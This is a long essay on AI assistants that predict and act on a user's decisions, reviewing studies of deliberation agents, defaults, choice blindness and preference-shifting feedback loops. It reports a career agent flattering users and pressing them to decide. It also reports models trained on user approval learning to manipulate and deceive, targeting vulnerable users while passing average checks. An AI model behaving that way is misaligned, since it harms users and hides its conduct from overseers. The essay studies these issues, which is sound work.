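In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), the philosopher Philipp Koralus argues that an AI can change people's minds without taking over their judgment if it works like a good philosophy tutor. He says that people aim for judgments that would survive an appropriate range of further questions, a state he calls "erotetic equilibrium". If a question moves Maya closer to such a judgment, the result is her own, whether she or the assistant thought of the question.

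A tutor's opinions about the subject affect which questions the tutor asks, but the student is free to answer differently from how the tutor would. An assistant could use its prediction in the same way. If it expects Maya to decline because moving frightens her, it can ask her about moving without saying what it expects.

Not every question helps someone decide. Koralus imagines someone in a hurry who is about to order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, which is what they would choose after careful thought. Then a question appears in the delivery app about whether they have seen what is most popular today. Afraid of missing out, they order something else, for a reason they would reject on reflection. Too many good questions can also be a problem. Someone enjoying dinner with friends doesn't have to consider whether another table has even better company, and a person who tried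 to answer every possible question would never decide anything.

Koralus supports this with argument and a list of design principles, without a trial. Two recent experiments tested related systems on personal decisions.

In *Reflecti-Mate*, Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026) built an agent that looks for gaps in a person's thinking. It sorts their thoughts into internal (such as feelings and values), external (such as money and other people's needs) and experiential (drawn from the past). Each thought scores one point, plus one for every supporting detail. Suppose Maya mentions the salary with two details, the rent with one, and her excitement with none. Her external score is 5 (3 + 2), her internal score is 1 and her experiential score is 0. To broaden her thinking, the agent would ask about the past, perhaps how she felt the last time she moved. At other times it asks her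 to say more about something she has only touched on. If she says she left a subject out on purpose, it should respect that.

A user model can guide deliberation without predicting the decision. In a test on 128 people facing major life decisions, participants felt that an agent with such a model helped them consider all sides better than a version without it. Their language also combined more kinds of thinking, while the version without the model drew much the same analytical language from everyone. But participants did not make a decision during the study, so it can't show whether they chose better.

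The other experiment, which Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) describe and reanalyse in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, followed people for longer. Young adults spent four days thinking about their careers, either by talking with an agent based on GPT-4o or by answering nearly the same questions in a written survey. In the larger of its two studies, which 224 people completed, those who talked with the agent ended up less committed to their plans and more doubtful than those who took the survey. The differences were small, with standardised effects of 0.04 to 0.08, and more doubt isn't always bad. The agent's users also became more flexible about their careers, and a month later they were exploring more possibilities. Still, the programme was meant to help people settle on a path, and the survey did that slightly better.

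### Flattery, pressure and fatigue

Nepal and colleagues looked for an explanation in the transcripts, using language models they had checked against human coders to label all 17,930 turns. In the larger study, the agent had instructions not to be "overly agreeable" and to ask gently challenging questions. It challenged people in 1.2% of its turns and praised or reassured them in 51.7%, though many of these were brief remarks such as "Great". More than half of the participants were not challenged once in the four days.

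The praise came about half the time, whether people were exploring an option, describing a bad day or typing a few words. An assistant that behaved like this with Maya would call declining a thoughtful choice on Tuesday and accepting a brave one on Wednesday.

Even so, people who received more praise ended up no worse on any measure. Pressing people to decide was the behaviour linked to a worse result. The agent asked each person to settle on something about ten times over the four days. About 15% of the answers were not decisions, because the person wanted to combine two options or didn't know. The agent nearly always asked again, and just over half of those exchanges ended in a commitment. These commitments were the most weakly worded in the study. People who faced more demands to decide finished with more doubt about their careers, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial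 doubt. This doesn't prove that the pressure caused the doubt, since the agent asked again whenever someone hesitated, and hesitant people may have ended up more doubtful anyway.

Nearly half of the requests for a decision also contained praise, often for one of the options. Someone who asks "that's a solid plan, so which one will you choose?" is also recommending an option.

Long conversations also wear people out, and the interruption budgets described earlier would limit that. Reflecti-Mate adapts more gently, becoming less likely to ask Maya about money again if she gives short answers about it. The assistant's own behaviour can also get worse during a long session. The career agent kept 82% of its early replies within its two-sentence limit, but only 62% after the fifteenth turn, and it often put several questions into one message. An assistant that helps Maya in four short conversations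 may therefore do better than one that tries to finish on Monday night.

Sometimes a person doesn't want this kind of help. If Maya thought the offer through on the train and asks for a polite refusal, questions about her values would only get in her way. Forethought suggests asking whether the user would thank the assistant for reframing the question, "either now or in hindsight". In one of its examples, an executive has to divide computing power between teams, and the assistant asks whether a meeting is the right way to decide. When the executive replies that there is no time for a longer process, the assistant gives a recommendation. But including "in hindsight" permits paternalism, because an assistant could justify nearly any number of unwanted questions by predicting that the user will be grateful later.

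### Guidance and manipulation

Flattery and pressure are visible in a transcript, but an assistant can also steer Maya by choosing which true and relevant facts to give her. She could check every fact and still not notice that the selection had influenced her.

An obvious remedy is to forbid the assistant to manipulate Maya, but manipulation is hard to define precisely. Manipulation and guidance both change what people want, and the usual distinction is whether they do so in a bad way or a good one. If Maya had a fixed aim, it would be easier to tell them apart by checking whether the assistant served or subverted that aim. But she is still forming her aim, and good advice helps shape it.

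Several ways of drawing the line run into trouble:

- The assistant could leave her values as they would have been if it had said nothing. But a true account of what the work involves might change what she cares about, and she might be glad of it.
- It could move her only towards what she would conclude after unlimited reflection. But nothing definite may settle what that is, as with the more extreme predictions in *LLMs as amplifiers, not assistants*.
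- It could have no interest in what she ends up believing. But an assistant that explains a pension scheme well has to care whether she understands it, and understanding it may change her decision.

A more promising rule is that the assistant should aim to help Maya understand the considerations, not to bring about any particular decision. It would explain the pension scheme again if she had misread it, but not if she understood it and still didn't care. This is only a partial answer, because the assistant still has to rely on someone's judgment to choose which considerations she should understand.

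Maya can supply some of that judgment herself. She can tell the assistant what she would count as manipulation and ask it to report borderline cases. If it says "I put the rent first because I expected it to matter most to you", she can ask for a different order. This works less well if the assistant can also influence what she objects to. If her standards shift gradually over months, she may approve of methods she would have rejected at the start.

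Forethought's rules also rely on openness. They would let an assistant raise a point that the user didn't ask about, including harm or benefit to other people, as long as it labels the point with a phrase such as "One thing that I'll flag separately". In the career example, the assistant should mention work with a positive social impact in case that appeals to the user. The label lets the user discount the point, but an assistant that raised the same point with millions of users could still change many careers.

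### What developers ask for and what models do

Developers have written some of these ideas into their public instructions. In August 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT should help people think through personal decisions, such as whether to leave a partner, rather than simply give them an answer. The 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, said they should not pursue an agenda of their own by steering users. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives.

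Forethought also suggests that an assistant should disagree when it has reason to and say when a decision looks too important to make quickly or alone. The Forethought author compared these recommendations with how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini handled several made-up requests. The assistants often began detailed analysis without asking whether the person was approaching the decision in the right way. The author spent only a couple of days on the project and calls its conclusions very tentative.

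Instructing an assistant to challenge people doesn't guarantee that it will. Nepal and colleagues found that the career agent mostly followed rules that could be checked by counting, such as the length limit, but largely failed to follow rules about manner. An earlier version of its instructions didn't mention challenging people, and the agent challenged them just as rarely, in 1.1% of turns. The researchers recommend rules that developers can verify, such as no praise in a message that asks for a decision. Where wording alone doesn't work, they suggest adding a second model whose only task is to raise one counterargument per session.

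*HumanAgencyBench* tested 20 models from 2024 and 2025, using 500 simulated requests for each kind of behaviour. Another model started each response at 10 points and deducted points for specific faults. The average scores are expressed as percentages. When users asked the models to make an important life decision for them, the average score for leaving the decision to the user was 38.7%.

| Developer | Average score for deferring important decisions |
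|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60.7% |
| Google | 42.5% |
| Meta | 30.3% |
| xAI | 21.4% |
| OpenAI | 21.2% |

Models from the same company differed widely. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.8% and its GPT-4.1 scored 3.5%. A typical response expressed some hesitation about making the decision but still recommended a course of action.

The average for encouraging learning was lower, at 30.5%. In these tests, users asked for help working something out and said they didn't want the answer. Models usually explained the solution step by step and then stated it. The best two, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-3, each scored 48.3%.

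The deferral scores are more reliable than the learning scores. The scoring model's agreement with the average human rating was 0.72 for deferral and 0.29 for learning, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The ranked models are all old now, so the ranking is weak evidence about today's assistants.

A low deferral score isn't always a failure either. *HumanAgencyBench* deducts points when a model makes the decision, even though the simulated user has asked it to and explained why. Forethought's draft would have the assistant make a recommendation if the user wants one and the assistant has enough context. The two agree about a stranger who describes a job offer in a single message, because no assistant could know enough to advise them. They could differ on Maya, whose assistant has years of her messages and might have enough context. If she asked whether to take the job, Forethought's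 draft could allow the assistant to say what it would do and why, while the benchmark would give a higher score for leaving the decision to her.

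## How a prediction changes the decision it predicts

If Maya declines the job without knowing what her assistant predicted, her decision is a fair test of the prediction. It isn't a fair test if, before deciding, she learns of the prediction or finds that the assistant has acted on it, because the prediction may then have influenced her decision.

### Knowing that a prediction exists

People may choose differently just because they believe an AI has predicted their choice. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this in four studies with 1,305 people, using a version of Newcomb's paradox, a thought experiment about prediction and choice.

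Each participant saw two boxes and could take both or only Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Participants didn't know the prediction, but they knew that nothing they did could change it or what was in Box B.

Taking both boxes therefore always pays a dollar more. Someone might still take only Box B if they treat their choice as a sign of what the AI predicted. If the AI is right with probability p, they expect 3p dollars from taking only Box B and 1 + 3(1 − p) dollars from taking both, so taking only Box B looks better to them when p is above two-thirds.

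| Study | What settled the outcome | Gave up the sure gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (200 people) | Random wheel | 26% |
| | AI prediction | 41% |
| 2 (601 people) | Random device | 15.3% |
| | AI prediction | 45% |
| | AI prediction, after a chat with the AI | 42% |
| 3 (303 people, imagined situations) | No prediction | 10.6% |
| | AI prediction | 26.7% |
| | Human expert's prediction | 36.6% |

In the first two studies combined, an AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Calling the predictor an AI was enough to produce this effect. Chatting with it in Study 2 made no significant difference, although the researchers had told the chatbot to make people feel "Understood" and to end by saying it knew what they would do next.

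One of the imagined situations in Study 3 resembles Maya's. A company has already interviewed you, and will make you an offer only if an AI has predicted that you won't interview elsewhere. The company's decision is final, but some participants declined an interview with an equally attractive employer anyway. Predictions by human experts had a stronger effect than predictions by AI, so people don't defer only to machines.

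Belief in the AI's accuracy doesn't fully explain these choices. Participants in Study 2 had no information about how accurate it was, and on average they guessed it would be right about 62 or 63 times in 100, which is below the two-thirds needed. Those who gave up the dollar did not rate it significantly more accurate than those who took both boxes did. Naito and Shirado think people must also feel bound to do what they expected themselves to do. Some written explanations suggest confusion instead. A few participants expected the AI to predict that they would play safe and take both boxes, so they took only Box B to defy it, even though that prediction would have left Box B empty.

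In Study 4, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result of each. The AI predicted "only Box B" in every round for about half of them and "both boxes" in every round for the rest. Its accuracy still rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. The rise came from the "both boxes" group, where the share taking only Box B fell to 30.6% by the last round. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures might have concluded that the AI was learning.

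Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, but the payments are a simpler explanation. Anyone in that group who took only Box B got nothing and had good reason to switch, while people in the other group who did the same got $3 and had less reason to. The prediction came true partly because it determined the rewards. An assistant that declined jobs before Maya saw them would similarly influence her decision, because it would leave her only the options that fit its forecast.

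No system in these studies made a real prediction. In Study 1, for example, the AI "predicted" Box B for everyone. The results show how people respond to something they believe can predict them, not how Maya would respond to a forecast based on years of her messages. Naito and Shirado suggest that a predictor with a proven record might influence people more, but they didn't test one. Participants also never saw a prediction before making the choice it was about, so the studies can't show what would happen if the assistant told Maya on Monday that she would probably decline.

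### An action already taken

The assistant can influence Maya more directly by acting. If it declines the job on Monday and then tells her, the refusal becomes the *default*, the outcome that stands unless she acts to change it.

Researchers usually study defaults by comparing opt-in forms, where people get something only if they ask for it, with opt-out forms, where they get it unless they refuse. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 such comparisons covering 73,675 people. On average, making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. For yes-or-no outcomes, the increase was about 27 percentage points. The results varied widely. Ten comparisons showed no clear effect, and two showed that the default reduced uptake.

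Suppose that 45% of people in Maya's position would decline if they had to write the refusal themselves, and that making refusal the default adds 27 percentage points. If an assistant prepared a refusal for each of them, to be sent on Friday unless they objected, 72% would let it be sent. The assistant's prediction that they would decline would then appear to be right for 72% of them instead of 45%, even though it had learned nothing about any of them.

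Jachimowicz and colleagues discuss three reasons why defaults work, and all three could apply to Maya. She may take the refusal as advice from an assistant that knows her well (endorsement). She may now see staying as the status quo and feel that taking the job would mean giving something up (endowment). Doing nothing is also easier than writing to the employer (ease). Defaults had larger effects in studies where they seemed to convey advice or reflect the status quo.

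Researchers disagree about how far to trust such figures. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects of *nudges*, changes in how a choice is presented that leave every option open, and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data to correct for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and the average fell to 0.04. For nudges that alter the structure of a choice, which include defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, and the evidence did not clearly favour either an effect or no effect.

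Some effects can be large even when the average is near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that the reanalysis reached zero partly by assuming that many studies with negative results had gone unpublished. Its own corrected estimate is 0.37, but that covers only positive results, so it is not an average across all studies. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* puts the effect of defaults at 0.58, but with only 14 observations the plausible range is 0.17 to 1.00. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that publication bias had inflated their estimate, but they warn that their test is unreliable when results vary so much.

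Defaults therefore probably influence many choices, but we shouldn't expect a 27-point effect in a new setting. An assistant's actions can also be much harder to undo than the defaults in most of these studies. Once the assistant has sent a refusal, Maya has to ask the employer to reopen the offer, and the employer may say no.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Experiments suggest that Maya often wouldn't object when the assistant got her wrong, because people can fail to notice that they have received something other than what they chose. This failure is called *choice blindness*.

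The card trick with swapped faces, described earlier, comes from *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005). The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of faces each and swapped three of each person's choices. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at once. The figure was no higher than 26% even when the researchers counted everyone who said afterwards that something had seemed wrong. People missed swaps between dissimilar faces as often as swaps between similar ones.

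When participants explained a choice they hadn't made, they were as certain, detailed and emotionally engaged as when they explained a real one. Some cited features that only the swapped-in face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally picked, so the first choice sometimes still influenced the explanation.

Some participants may have noticed but been too polite to say so. According to BPS, Johansson said that interviews afterwards ruled this out, but *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites recent pupil measurements suggesting that some people do notice without reporting it. This matters for psychology but makes little difference to an assistant, because a user who notices a mistake and lets it pass leaves the same record as one who never noticed.

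Wu found a similar effect in the work people do to train AI. Fifty participants chose the better of two AI responses and then explained their choice. In 200 cases, the next page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their choice. They did not object in 91% of these cases.

People are more likely to notice a swapped choice when they care about the subject. Wu reports that participants in earlier work on moral attitudes immediately detected between a third and a half of the reversals. A job matters more to Maya than a photograph does, and nobody has shown that people overlook a swapped career decision. But the participants in these experiments had made their own choice seconds earlier. If the assistant declines the offer before Maya has thought about it, she has no choice of her own to compare the refusal with.

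### What 85% approval can hide

Her approval afterwards is therefore weak evidence that a prediction was right. Suppose the assistant handles 100 small choices for her, and 70 of its predictions match what she would have chosen without it. She approves all 70. If she also accepts half of the other 30, her approval rate is:

0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.85

The assistant then records an accuracy of 85%. If it had also been 85% confident in each prediction, it would appear perfectly calibrated.

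More generally, if a fraction m of predictions match and she accepts a fraction a of the mismatches, the recorded accuracy is m + (1 − m)a. The same 85% could come from very different assistants:

| Share of mismatches she accepts | Predictions that really match |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| 25% | 80% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 75% | 40% |
| 85% | None |

The difference could determine whether the assistant should act. In the earlier coffee example, where a wanted bag saves one unit of trouble and a returned one causes four, the assistant would calculate from its records a net gain of 25 units over 100 orders. She actually gains 70 units from the bags she wanted, loses 60 on the 15 she returns, and keeps another 15 she wouldn't have chosen. Ordering is worthwhile only if she loses less than two-thirds of a unit on each unwanted bag she keeps.

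That may well be true of coffee. She might even come to prefer the new kind, in which case she would have benefited from the assistant's wrong prediction. But her approval can't show whether she prefers it or is putting up with a mistake.

### When accepted actions become training data

Assistants learn from records like these. *Promptile* (2026), a system that suggests reusable pieces of a user's past prompts, records whether the user accepts, rejects, replaces or revises each suggestion, and uses those responses to adjust later suggestions. If Maya's assistant learns from its actions the same way, it will treat the 15 mistakes she accepted as examples of what she likes.

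Suppose the assistant correctly estimated at first that there was a 70% chance she would choose the coffee herself. That is below the 80% threshold for ordering, so it puts the bag in her basket as a draft. She pays for half of the bags she wouldn't have picked herself. The assistant's records now show that she buys the coffee 85% of the time, so it raises its estimate and starts ordering on its own. Her taste hasn't changed, but the assistant's drafts led to extra approvals that pushed its estimate over the threshold.

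Maya's taste may change too. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that choosing something can make people value it more, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Wu reports that people who accepted a swapped face carried the new preference into later choices, and that secretly reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote. If half of Maya's 15 accepted mistakes became real preferences, the assistant's true match rate would rise from 70% to 77.5% because her preferences had moved toward its predictions. If she kept accepting mistakes at the same rate, her approval rate would rise to almost 89%.

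*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that repeated selection may reflect an existing preference, earlier exposure or both, and that such feedback loops don't always escalate. According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), a chatbot and its user settle into routines together. The chatbot offers possibilities, the user reinforces some of them, and the range of possibilities narrows.

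Ordinary tests may not reveal the problem. Wu reversed some of the human judgments used to train *reward models*, which score AI responses to guide further training. Reversing 10% of the judgments lowered accuracy on a standard test by only 0.9 percentage points. Errors in close calls did far more damage. When Wu reversed the 30% of judgments where the two responses were most evenly matched, the smaller of two models reversed its ranking of about 40% of the test pairs, almost as many as when half of all the judgments were reversed at random. Close calls are also where Maya would have least reason to object. Wu's test data were clean, whereas an assistant that tests itself on actions Maya has accepted is using the same flawed records for both learning and testing.

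*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models mathematically how an AI's action can change both the world and how a person evaluates it. In its example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. He rates the first one −100. It converts him, and he rates each later one +100. An AI that maximises the sum of his ratings will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, since −100 + 100 + 100 is above zero.

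The obvious remedy is to specify which of a person's judgments the AI should satisfy. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing so, and four of them show the difficulty for Maya:

| Judgment the assistant tries to satisfy | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Maya's at the end | It may change her views in any way that makes her approve afterwards |
| Maya's at the start | It may hold her to views she would have outgrown |
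| Maya's as it would have developed without the assistant | It can't help her improve on that, and someone has to estimate it |
| Every judgment she could come to hold | It may act only if all of them favour acting over doing nothing, which could rule out almost everything |

Carroll and colleagues say that relying on the final judgment gives an AI "carte blanche" to influence people. An assistant relies on that judgment when it counts Maya's later approval as success. Retraining the assistant on fresh data doesn't necessarily help. After three years of refusals made on her behalf, Maya may have bought a flat and say sincerely that she isn't the kind of person who moves, and retraining on her latest messages would teach the assistant the same thing.

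Each of the eight standards either rewards influence that people may not want or makes the AI so cautious that it often does nothing. These results come from simplified examples and show what training would reward, but not how often real assistants change people's preferences.

Experiments with simulated users show that the incentive can affect real models. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to win users' approval, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else, so a company that checked average behaviour could easily miss the manipulation.

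### Holding some predictions back

Medicine has the same problem, except that acting on a medical prediction tends to make it false. Doctors use a score to estimate a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure, and prescribe aspirin if the risk is high. Fewer of the high-risk women then develop the condition. A new score based on their records would underestimate the risk for similar women, who might then go without aspirin.

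Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, propose keeping a *holdout set*, a random group of patients for whom doctors don't calculate a score. Researchers would then build the next score from this group's records. Treatment for patients in the group is less well targeted, but Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that this can still be the more ethical choice, because otherwise everyone gets inaccurate scores. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the total loss for a population of size N can be kept to growth on the order of N^(2/3), so a population 1,000 times larger would have only about 100 times the loss.

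For Maya, the assistant could pick one in ten of her small choices at random, record its forecast where she can't see it, and ask her an open question with nothing already in the basket. The selection has to be random because, if the assistant asked only when it was unsure, it couldn't use her answers to check the predictions it was confident enough to act on. If she makes ten such choices a week, she would answer about 50 questions a year, giving a margin of error of about 10 percentage points around 85%. That is usually enough to tell an assistant that is right 85% of the time from one that is right 70%. At 0.1 units of attention per question, the check would take 5 units a year. If she finds questions tiresome and each takes 0.7 units, it would take 35.

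The assistant could also stop treating silence as approval and learn only from what Maya says. *UPSHIFT* (2026) learns from follow-up messages in which users try to change an AI's response, assuming that, on average, they are trying to get something they would like better. An assistant that relied on such corrections would learn more slowly and would still learn nothing from mistakes Maya never noticed.

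Neither method works well for job offers, which are too rare to sample. Holding back a prediction about one simply means letting Maya decide.

Holding back choices also can't show how much the assistant has already changed Maya. If it has been ordering her the same coffee for two years, her answer to an open question may reflect two years of drinking it. To detect such changes, a company would have to compare its users with similar people who had never had the assistant, and those people would go without its help during the comparison. Even then, the company would learn how much its users had changed on average, but not what Maya would have come to like without the assistant.

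## Whose decision it is when the prediction is right

Suppose someone solved these measurement problems, and Maya's assistant knew for certain that she would decline the job after a week's thought. The only thing to weigh against her free evening would then be V, the value to her of making the decision herself. Whether she could still complain depends on what that value consists of.

### What choosing is good for

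Scanlon (1986), in *The Significance of Choice*, gives three reasons why people want outcomes to depend on their own choices. One is the *predictive* value of choice. In a restaurant, he wants food he will enjoy, and his own order is usually a good guide to that. This value varies with the circumstances. His order is a worse guide if he is drunk or trying to impress his companions with his French. If he doesn't know the cuisine, a more knowledgeable friend may order better for him.

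Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, rather than let her pick something she likes, because the present then shows what he feels about her and how much attention he has paid. He calls this *demonstrative* value. He writes his own lectures for the same reason, although a talented graduate student might write better ones, and he feels even more strongly about choosing his career and where he works. Demonstrative value can also be negative. If a friend and a stranger were competing for a job, he might want someone else to decide, so that the result would not reflect on his loyalty.

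The third reason is *symbolic*. Where adults normally choose for themselves, not having a choice suggests that someone thinks they are incompetent. Scanlon might order his own dinner, even if he eats worse, to avoid admitting in public how little he knows about food.

A perfect forecast replaces only the predictive value of choosing. If an assistant knew which dish Scanlon would enjoy, reading the menu would not get him a better dinner. If it also knew which present he would have picked for his wife, and bought it for him, she would unwrap the same object. The present would still reflect his taste, because the forecast was based on his taste, but it wouldn't show that he had spent an afternoon thinking about her.

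Likewise, if Maya's assistant turns down more money so that she can stay near her friends, they learn mainly that the assistant can predict her choices well, and less about Maya than if she had turned the money down herself.

The symbolic loss could shrink over time. Adults currently answer their own job offers, so an assistant that bypasses Maya may seem to treat her as incapable. If everyone's assistant answered job offers, bypassing her would no longer imply anything about her competence. But a refusal would then reflect even less of the person who received the offer.

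People also disagree about how much a choice is worth. Scanlon gives the example of the buzzer that sounds when a driver hasn't fastened a seat belt, which some people resent as a real loss of freedom but he considers trivial. When people argue about rules for everyone, they have to use rough standard values, such as the assumption that choosing whom to live with matters a great deal. A company that sets the defaults for millions of assistants has to do the same. Maya's own assistant could try to estimate how much she cares about each choice, but that would be a second prediction, about how much she would mind not being asked.

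### What "she would have agreed" can justify

Someone who acts without permission often says that the other person would have agreed. Philosophers call this kind of agreement *hypothetical consent*. Enoch discusses an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion and would accept it if she were awake. He considers two objections to relying on what she would have said.

One objection is that consent is something a person does. An owner makes it permissible for you to drive a car by lending it to you, and one who merely would have lent it has not done that. Enoch compares hypothetical consent to hypothetical water, which does not relieve thirst.

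The other objection is that hypothetical consent does no work of its own. The argument has five steps:

1. The doctor may give the transfusion because the patient would have consented.
2. She would have consented because of certain reasons, such as wanting to live.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So the doctor may give the transfusion because the patient wants to live.
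5. So her hypothetical consent adds nothing.

Enoch accepts everything up to step 4 and rejects the move to step 5. Several different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. A biologist may need to know only that it dissolves, because the same thing would happen in the cell whichever structure was responsible. Similarly, the patient might have agreed because she feared death, felt a duty to her family or wanted to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may treat her in all of these cases, it matters only that she would have agreed, not why.

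That reply shows only that hypothetical consent could matter. To find out when it does, Enoch asks what purpose real consent serves and whether hypothetical consent can serve it too. Real water is useful because it relieves thirst, and hypothetical water can't do that. Real consent serves two purposes.

One is *non-alienation*, being treated in line with one's own deep commitments. Enoch compares two unconscious patients who would both refuse a transfusion if awake. One is a Christian Scientist whose refusal comes from a faith central to who she is. The other is terrified of needles and may regard the fear as something to overcome. Enoch thinks a doctor may treat the man who fears needles, but treating the Christian Scientist remains morally troubling because it would be an assault on her self. A doctor can respect her commitments without hearing from her, so hypothetical consent can serve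 non-alienation if it reflects what people deeply care about.

The other purpose is *sovereignty*, having the final say. Enoch imagines that his daughter, worried about his health, won't pass him the salt at dinner. He tells her that he understands the risk, that it is his body and his life, and that he wants the salt. None of his deep commitments depends on salting his dinner, but the decision is still his. What he would have decided in other conditions is irrelevant, so hypothetical consent can't serve this purpose.

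Enoch also mentions a case from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil. A colleague is away, and you want to borrow one of his books. He would gladly lend it if you asked, but he would resent your taking it without asking. You can predict his answer correctly and still wrong him by acting on your prediction.

### What Maya could still object to

If the assistant knows that Maya would decline the offer because she wants to stay near her friends, then declining it for her fits her deep commitments, and she has no complaint about alienation. She can still complain that the offer was hers to answer, and that complaint would hold even if the assistant were always right.

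She is unlikely to say this about coffee. Enoch reports the philosopher Tom Dougherty's suggestion that small matters may work differently. If a passenger is asleep when the train reaches its last stop, it seems fine to wake them with a gentle touch, since they would surely want it. Reordering Maya's usual coffee is much the same.

A defender of anticipation could reply that the assistant can predict resentment too. On this view, it should leave the offer alone if Maya would resent its answering, and may decline if she wouldn't mind. But this treats her final say as one preference among others. Whether that is right depends on whether sovereignty matters in itself or only because it usually goes along with non-alienation, which Enoch leaves open. If people need the final say mainly because others tend to misjudge what they care about, an assistant that never misjudged Maya would remove most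 of the reason for leaving the decision to her. But she would still have a claim to the final say, however accurate the assistant was, if sovereignty matters in itself.

The salt case supports the view that sovereignty matters in itself, since Enoch has a complaint even if his daughter judged his values correctly. But he has told her what he wants, whereas on Monday Maya hasn't said anything about the job. The colleague hasn't said anything about the book either, and his complaint still seems reasonable, although part of it may be about respect for his property. The cases favour this view but don't prove it. The assistant can act well without settling the matter, because Maya is awake and has until Friday, and asking her is acceptable on either view.

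### The dispute over incapacitated patients

Doctors can't ask an unconscious patient what they want, so bioethicists have argued for years about whether an accurate prediction would be enough to respect the patient's autonomy, mostly when discussing the patient preference predictors described earlier. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, reviewed 16 publications and found more arguments against these systems than for them. The number of arguments doesn't show which side is right, but several of the objections would apply even to a system that made very few mistakes.

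The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objects to using statistics about groups to predict what a patient would want. In a standard example from law, a blue bus kills a man in a town where the Blue Bus Company owns 99% of the blue buses. Many legal scholars think a court shouldn't hold the company liable on that figure alone, even though civil cases normally need a probability only just above 50%. The figure leaves out anything the company did to make its buses safer. Sharadin argues that a prediction based on a patient's age and education similarly leaves out the patient's ability to form and revise preferences for reasons.

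Defenders of the predictors reply that a characteristic can help predict a choice without causing it. People born in one region may be less likely to want aggressive treatment, but using that fact doesn't imply that their birthplace made the decision. Doctors can also combine the prediction with evidence from relatives. In court, the bus statistic would have to overturn a presumption that the company is not liable, but when neither treatment is medically better, there is often no presumption to overturn, and someone has to choose.

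This last reply is convincing for hospitals but wouldn't help Maya's assistant. The presumption about job offers is that the person who receives one will answer it.

Another objection is that a predictor can rely on facts the patient would not count as reasons. The philosopher Stephen John imagines Jane, an elderly woman who has been an observant Catholic all her life. Jane might see her religion, but not her age, as a reason to choose a treatment, while a predictor would use both. John argues that respecting her means relying on considerations she would accept as her own.

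The defenders answer that her age is evidence of what she wants, and that nobody is offering it as a reason for treating her. They also distinguish between what happens to a patient and how others reach the decision. Suppose a patient doesn't want her doctors to consider where she was born, but including it would raise the chance of a correct prediction from 55% to 75%. Using her birthplace would make her life more likely to go as she wanted, but would go against her separate wish about how the decision is made. The defenders think the outcome usually matters more, although if a patient objected to the whole system, that would be a reason not to use it.

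They support this with an imaginary game show in which your spouse guesses which medical treatments you would want, and you win a million dollars if every guess is right. You would presumably want your spouse to use any method that worked, whether or not it followed your own reasoning. But the example is weaker support than it seems, because a contestant cares only about the result, which determines the prize, while the critics say that patients may care about the method too.

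Earp and colleagues offer a partial answer for their personalised predictor, which would learn from a patient's own records. It could give relatives a reason to examine, such as an old email in which the patient, after a friend's father had a stroke, wrote that he would never want to be kept alive like that. The relatives could judge whether the email was relevant even if the software didn't understand it in any deep sense.

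Critics also doubt that such records show who someone really is, since people post flattering versions of themselves online. Earp and colleagues reply that conversations about future care have the same problem, since people may stress family or religion to please their listeners and say less about wanting freedom. They suggest that patients should say in advance, where possible, which records a predictor may use.

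Earp and colleagues say the predictor should look for the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have chosen something else out of panic or weakness of will. They wouldn't withhold drugs given by needle just because a morbid fear of needles had stopped the patient from agreeing to them. This matches Enoch's view of the unconscious man with the same fear.

It would be a dangerous aim for an assistant whose user is awake. Enoch imagines a devout Christian Scientist who, conscious and facing death, gives in to temptation and asks for the transfusion. Enoch thinks doctors should clearly give it to him, and suggests that sovereignty may be one reason. If so, what people say when they are able to speak can outrank even their deepest commitments. An assistant that accepted the job for Maya because her reluctance was "only fear" would treat her as though she were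 unconscious.

### Deciding in advance

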